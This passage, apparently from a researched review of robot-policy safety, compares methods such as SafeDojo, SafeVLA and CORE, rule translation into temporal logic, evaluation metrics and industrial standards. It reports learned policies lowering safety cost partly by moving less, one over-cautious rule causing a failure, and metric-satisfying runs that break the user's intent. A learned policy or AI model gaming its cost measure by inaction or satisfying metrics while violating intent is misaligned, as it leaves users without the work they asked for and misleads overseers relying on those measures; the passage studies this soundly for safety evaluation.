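SafeDojo has a substantial lead on Level I. On Level II it leads by about one run in 800, so the results don't show that it generalises to new obstacle positions any better than SafeVLA's method. AEGIS greatly improved π₀.₅ in its developers' tests but made this policy worse, so the benefit of a filter seems to depend heavily on the policy it is applied to.

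Across five tasks on a real arm, SafeDojo completed 70% of runs without a collision. This was the highest average of the methods tested, though the number of trials was modest. The demonstrations from the real robot were all collision-free, and the examples of collisions all came from simulation, 750 for each group of tasks.

The designers still had to choose a starting value for the adjustable multiplier λ, and their choice affected the results. On one task, the safe success rate was 38% when λ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2, and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, which left little time to correct a poor starting value. Adjusting λ helped only slightly on the same task, since keeping it fixed lowered safe success from 48% to 46% and raised overall success from 60% to 68%.

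At the end of training, the predicted cost was 0.101, half the limit. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that this doesn't show that the real robot meets the limit, because the safety head's predictions can be wrong and the video model's errors accumulate over a long run. The collision labels are also only yes or no, so they don't distinguish a light touch from a blow during training.

### Foreseeing hazards or reacting to them

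A policy could lower its safety cost by recognising danger early, by responding quickly once it touches something, or by moving less. In *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tried to distinguish between these possibilities. They trained policies for simulated cars, not VLAs, using the same kind of multiplier as SafeVLA. They added scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a phrase such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Scores for desirable phrases increased the reward, and the average score for dangerous phrases fed into the multiplier.

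A catastrophe here is a run whose safety cost exceeds four times the limit. Adding CLIP lowered the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest driving setting, hardly changed it in the middle one, and raised it from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest.

The danger scores fed into the multiplier λ did not cause the improvement in the hardest setting. Removing them and replaying the recorded updates changed λ by less than 0.0004 in any run. A better detector would not have changed this, because λ is updated from one average per 20,000 steps, which discards when the danger appeared. Any method of this kind has the same limitation. Tetteh and Fleming note that a network trained to predict future costs can still attribute the cost of a collision to the steps before it, so a policy may learn to brake early that way.

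They also tested whether the CLIP scores gave early warning of collisions on a simulated racing track. A useful danger score would be higher in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision than at other times. They measured this with a statistic that is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The danger score got between 0.20 and 0.46, which means it tended to be lower before a collision. The scores therefore gave no useful early warning on that track. This result doesn't directly apply to ShieldVLA, whose scoring model answers specific questions about distance and heading, or to SafeDojo, whose safety head learns to predict contact from proposed actions.

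Some of the lower costs came from cars moving less. On the racing track, no car completed any of the seven stages in 1,000 runs, and the methods with lower costs were mostly those whose cars travelled less. In the hardest driving setting, 28.6% of runs with the CLIP scores had no cost and little reward, compared with 5.2% of runs without them.

SafeVLA's success rate on ordinary tasks didn't fall, so inactivity can't explain its results there. SafeDojo also finished its Level I runs in fewer steps than the imitation policy, 269 compared with 288. On the impossible tasks, SafeVLA's low safety cost comes partly from stopping, which is the right response to those tasks.

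SafeVLA's blind-spot violations give a better indication of whether the robot anticipates collisions, because avoiding them requires it to remember an obstacle it can no longer see. SafeVLA's base policy receives the last 100 steps as input, so information about the obstacle is often available. Training under the safety cost limit reduced blind-spot violations by 71% and corner violations by 93%. Blind-spot violations made up more than 60% of the remaining safety cost.

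## What the rules and the tests cover

A robot could hold a mug of boiling water over a child's head without breaking any of SafeVLA's five cost rules, because the rules cover only contact with objects and disturbance of them. Barrier functions and token masks also enforce only a stated distance or formula, so they don't protect against hazards that nobody specified.

A written rule may still fail to block the hazard it describes. Suppose a parent tells the kitchen robot to keep hot things away from the child. Before software can use this instruction to block a proposed action, it has to turn the sentence into a formula, match the formula's terms to real objects, and measure the distance between them, and each step can lose part of what the parent meant.

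### From a sentence to a formula

In signal temporal logic, the rule might become

φ = G ( T(x) > 50 °C → d(x, child) > 1 m )

where T(x) is the temperature of an object x, d(x, child) is its distance from the child, and the arrow means "if … then". The parent gave neither number, so somebody has to choose both. Ordinary STL also has no way of writing "every object", so the software needs a copy of the formula for each object on a list, and the rule doesn't cover anything missing from that list. The child can also break the rule by running up to a mug on the counter while the robot stands still. The sentence doesn't settle whether the robot should then move the mug, or only avoid carrying it towards the child.

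Language models can do much of the translation. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, tested it with linear temporal logic, the logic used for shields. They counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula:

| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small local translator |
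|---|---|---|---|
| Robot visits places and handles objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Nested rules, one condition inside another | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

In this logic a condition is either true or false, so the models didn't have to choose distances or temperatures. Even so, the best model got about a quarter of the nested rules wrong.

Schön and colleagues' local translator runs on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. For the first and third sets of instructions, it answers fixed questions, such as whether there is a place the robot must never enter, and software assembles the formula from the answers. Every output is therefore a valid formula, but its meaning can be wrong, for example because of a single extra G. "G(child in kitchen → stove off)" requires the stove to be off whenever a child is in the kitchen, while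 "G(child in kitchen → G(stove off))" requires it to stay off forever once a child has entered.

The fixed questions also limit which rules the translator can express:

P(correct) = P(rule is expressible) × P(correct, given that it is)

For the first set of instructions, the questions could express 99.4% of the reference formulas, so nearly all the errors came from wrong answers.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), a translator that builds the formula piece by piece by querying a language model, asks the user for help when the model's answers are too uncertain. It calibrates its uncertainty threshold on translations with known answers, much as BOKBO calibrates its cut-off, so that the share of correct translations reaches a level the designer chooses. This guarantee may not hold for unfamiliar kinds of task. It also covers only whether the formula matches the instruction, so if a parent forgets to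 mention sharp objects, the system won't ask about knives.

### From words to objects and distances

In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) measured how well models match phrases to the things they refer to, separately from how well they translate the logic. When they replaced each phrase with a placeholder, a fine-tuned model translated the logic perfectly on all three of their datasets. But models also had to match phrases to items, such as "glass for alcoholic beverage" to "wine_glass" in a warehouse with 80 kinds of object. Even with the possible items listed in its prompt, the best model matched only 34% of the warehouse phrases, and it matched every phrase in a sentence only 13% of the time.

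The best complete system was right for 46% of the warehouse sentences and up to 60% elsewhere. The 46% is higher than the 13%, probably because the test checked each formula on two sample runs, and a formula about the wrong object can still give the right result on both. The matching used GPT-4.1 mini and older models, so current models would probably do better.

A robot also has to find the objects in its camera images. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, built a system called CORE that performs the whole chain on a mobile robot:

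1. A vision-language model receives a camera image and outputs conditions such as "around the wet-floor sign is unsafe".
2. A segmentation model finds the matching pixels.
3. Depth readings place those pixels on a map of the floor with 20 cm cells.
4. A barrier function keeps the robot out of the unsafe cells.

The barrier function caused none of the failures in these tests. In simulation, three of 60 runs failed, two because the model didn't produce the right rule in time and one because of an error in locating objects. On a real robot dog, four of 30 runs failed, one because of an over-cautious rule and three because the software missed something or got its location wrong.

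Timing would be a bigger problem with a child in the room. The vision-language model took 4.1 seconds per image on average, and a child walking at one metre per second covers about four metres in that time. The map can add to the delay because it treats a cell as safe if at least half of the depth points recorded there were safe. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the map as keeping a running count, so a cell with 1,000 safe points would need more than 1,000 unsafe ones before it changed. They leave changing environments to future work.

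The parent's rule is harder still, because an ordinary camera doesn't measure temperature. A mug of hot tea can look the same as a cold one, so the software needs a thermal sensor or a record that the robot has just filled the mug from the kettle. The distance also depends on which part of the child the software measures to. If it uses the middle of the child's body, an outstretched hand could be half a metre closer to the mug than the software calculates.

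### Rules that never trigger, conflict or forbid everything

If the software never detects the child, it never finds a violation either. Kim and colleagues call this vacuous satisfaction: an "if … then" rule holds because its condition never occurs. STL scores have the same weakness. The score of "if A then B" is

ρ(A → B) = max( −ρ(A), ρ(B) )

If the software estimates the temperature of 80 °C tea as 20 °C, −ρ(A) is positive and the rule counts as satisfied, even if the child is holding the mug. A test report should therefore include how often the condition was true, measured independently of the robot's detector.

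Two sensible rules can also conflict. Suppose a second rule requires hot pans to stay within half a metre of a heatproof mat. If the child is standing next to the mat, the pan can't be both that close to the mat and a metre from the child. Software can check formulas for contradictions in advance, though the computation can become very demanding for long rules. It would find no contradiction here, because the pan can satisfy both rules when the child is elsewhere. The conflict arises only in certain scenes, so the designer has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority. Stopping doesn't resolve the conflict if the robot is already holding the pan beside the child.

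A single rule can be too strict. With a threshold of 30 °C, the child's own skin would count as hot, so no action could satisfy a rule that keeps hot things a metre from the child. In a kitchen 1.5 metres wide, the one-metre rule may prevent the robot from carrying tea past the child at all. Loosening the rule lets the robot move more freely but also allows more hazards. As Kim and colleagues note, a planner can satisfy a rule that is too narrow and still violate what the user wanted.

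### Written principles and context

Developers can also leave the rules in ordinary language and have a model apply them. They call a list of such rules a robot constitution. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated constitutions automatically in 2025, partly from hospital reports of injuries. With the best of them, a model's judgements matched human ones 84.3% of the time on their ASIMOV benchmark. A constitution can cover situations that nobody has turned into formulas, but an error rate of about 16% is too high for it to be the only protection. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) also objects that principles inside a model set no boundary between its decisions and the motors, so nothing else stops the action if the model misjudges a situation.

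In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue that robots need safeguards that take account of context. A chatbot can refuse to give bomb-building instructions in almost any conversation, but a robot action such as pouring hot water is dangerous only in some scenes. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the researchers recommend clearer constitutions, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that include information about safety.

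CORE provides some evidence for the argument. In simulated tasks that led the robot towards a hazard, such as an area closed off by traffic cones, CORE prevented the violation 93% of the time. A version using rules that a language model had written in advance, without images of the scene, did so 17% of the time, and a filter that only avoided obstacles never did. Ravichandran and colleagues chose tasks where avoiding obstacles would not be enough, so CORE's advantage would be smaller in ordinary use. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) applies a similar idea to plans, generating rules for the situation and then a plan that obeys them.

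The main argument against relying on context is that the same kind of model can misjudge a scene both when acting and when writing rules. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* recommends safety layers that work even if the AI is wrong, such as protected zones around people. The two approaches are compatible if the contextual rules can only add restrictions. A model could then widen the zone around a child when the robot is carrying tea, but could never remove it.

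### What a safety claim rests on

Kim and colleagues distinguish three grades of evidence. A formal guarantee is a proof that a rule holds under stated assumptions. SafeDec's guarantee, for example, assumes that its motion model is correct. Statistical evidence, such as BOKBO's calibration, gives an upper limit on how often something goes wrong, provided that future cases resemble the calibration data. Empirical evidence is what happened in tests, such as SafeVLA's lower safety costs. It may not carry over to other situations.

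A safety proof doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents. AEGIS has one, but 31% of its runs with gripper rotation still included a collision, mainly because of perception errors, which the proof assumes don't occur.

CORE comes with a statistical certificate that at least 90% of runs will stay out of unsafe areas, if its estimate of how often the model detects hazards is right. As support, Ravichandran and colleagues cite simulations in which CORE handled 28 of 30 hazardous runs correctly. But even if those runs were independent, the true failure rate could be almost 20% at 95% confidence. The runs were five repeats each of six tasks, so they contain less information than 30 different tasks would.

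### One run, five scores

The same run can score well on one measure used in robot safety papers and badly on another. Four imaginary runs of the mug task, with hot tea in the mug, illustrate this. Task success means the mug reached the rack, and safe success means it got there without a collision. Cumulative cost is the number of steps with unwanted contact, and rule satisfaction means the run satisfied the parent's rule φ.

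| What the robot did | Task success | Safe success | Cumulative cost | Collision avoided | Rule φ satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried the mug 20 cm past the child's face | Yes | Yes | 0 | Yes | No |
| Rubbed against a cupboard for ten steps, then delivered the mug | Yes | No | 10 | No | Yes |
| Knocked a knife onto the floor in one step, then delivered the mug | Yes | No | 1 | No | Yes |
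| Stopped when the child came near, and never delivered the mug | No | No | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The run the parent wanted to prevent gets a perfect score on four of the five measures, while the run in which the robot stopped fails both success measures, even though stopping may have been right. Kim and colleagues therefore want test records to distinguish safe success, safe failure, unsafe success and unsafe failure.

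Tests that use thresholds can also miss harm. Kim and colleagues describe a test that fails a robot if its contact force exceeds 30 newtons for three steps in a row, so a robot that hits much harder for only two steps would pass.

Sakano, Harrington and Xu (2026), in *From Language to Logic*, recommend recording when a robot breaks each rule and by what margin, instead of only an overall success rate. One of their rules requires a drone to leave a grassy area within five seconds of entering it. A drone that makes ten four-second visits obeys this rule, even though it spends much more time over grass than a drone that breaks the rule with a single six-second visit. Their architecture is theoretical, and they assume someone has already translated the rules into STL correctly.

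### Unsafe proposals and executed violations

All five measures describe what the robot did. If a filter checks the policy's proposals first, they don't show how often the policy proposed something unsafe. Suppose u is the share of proposals that are unsafe and m is the share of those that the filter misses. Then

rate of executed violations = u × m

A policy that proposes unsafe actions 20% of the time, with a filter that misses 1% of them, executes an unsafe action in 0.2% of decisions. That is the same rate as a policy that proposes them 1% of the time with a filter that misses 20%. If steam fogs the camera and both filters stop working, the first policy's rate rises to 20% and the second's to 1%. A policy can also have a low count of unsafe actions because it is clumsy, as MolmoAct2 was in RoboHarm.

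Tests should therefore log both unsafe proposals and executed violations. For each decision, the log would include the action chunk the policy proposed, whether the filter approved it, the command the robot carried out, and what happened next. Counting the filter's rejections would not reliably measure unsafe proposals, because false alarms would raise the count and misses would lower it. A separate judge could replay a sample of proposals, including some the filter approved, in a simulator starting from the recorded state.

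The recorded state may be wrong. *open questions in physical ai safety* points out that a robot's log records the state the robot perceived, which is also the state a filter acts on. If the robot never detected a child, the replay won't include the child either, so the test area needs its own cameras or position tracking.

A policy that keeps proposing the same blocked motion for five seconds may add dozens of unsafe proposals to the count from one mistake, so the log should group them into incidents. The filter also changes where the arm goes, so the policy may propose different actions with the filter running than it would without it. A simulated test with the filter off would measure that difference.

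### What 200 clean runs allow

Suppose a robot completes 200 independent test runs without a violation. If the true probability of a violation is p per run, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The highest p for which that chance is still at least 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149

So the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a household robot that did 20 such tasks a day would cause about 109 violations a year. After n clean runs, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) similarly point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that moves as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements.

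The calculated limit is too low if the runs aren't independent. If the 200 runs consist of 40 scenes repeated five times each, and repeats of a scene always end the same way, there are only 40 independent results, and the limit rises to 7.2%. The limit for encounters with the hazard depends on how many there were. If the child came near a hot object in only 12 runs, the violation rate in such encounters could be as high as 22%. The result applies only to situations like those in the test.

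### Beyond the simulator

Many of these tests run in simulation, where the software can know every object's exact position and the contact forces are only approximate. Kim and colleagues warn that a policy moved to a real robot can keep its success rate but become unsafe, for example by exceeding force limits or triggering interventions too late. Moving to a different robot raises the same problem, because a force limit that suits a soft gripper may not suit a rigid one.

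Tests that use short tasks have other gaps. If each run lasts a minute, 200 runs cover less than three and a half hours of operation. At a violation rate of 1.5% per task, a robot that does 20 tasks in a row has a 26% chance of at least one violation. A test that ends when the mug reaches the rack also misses delayed harm, such as a fire that starts an hour later because the robot left the hot plate on.

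### What the standards require

Kim and colleagues name ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, and its American counterpart, R15.06, as the rules that govern physical safety. ISO 10218 requires a risk assessment of the robot and its surroundings. It also requires safety functions, such as emergency stops and limits on speed or force, that are reliable enough for the risk. A common reliability target, performance level d, allows less than one dangerous failure of a safety function per million hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three million hours without such a failure, or over 340 years for one robot running continuously. Engineers therefore rely largely on component data and fault-tolerant designs.

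These requirements apply to the safety functions, and the standard doesn't limit how often a learned policy may propose something dangerous. In practice, the certified functions have to keep people safe even when the policy is wrong. A force limit can prevent the arm from crushing a child's hand, but it won't prevent the robot from pouring boiling water on it. ISO 10218 doesn't cover home robots, though a separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots.

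Developers' own safety features may not meet these standards. Google DeepMind, in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, describes models that stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but warns that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, which reviewed public policy in the United States, Britain and the European Union, concludes that existing rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars are insufficient for robots controlled by AI. It recommends mandatory testing and certification. Certification rules would also need to cover updates, because further training can change which actions a learned policy proposes.
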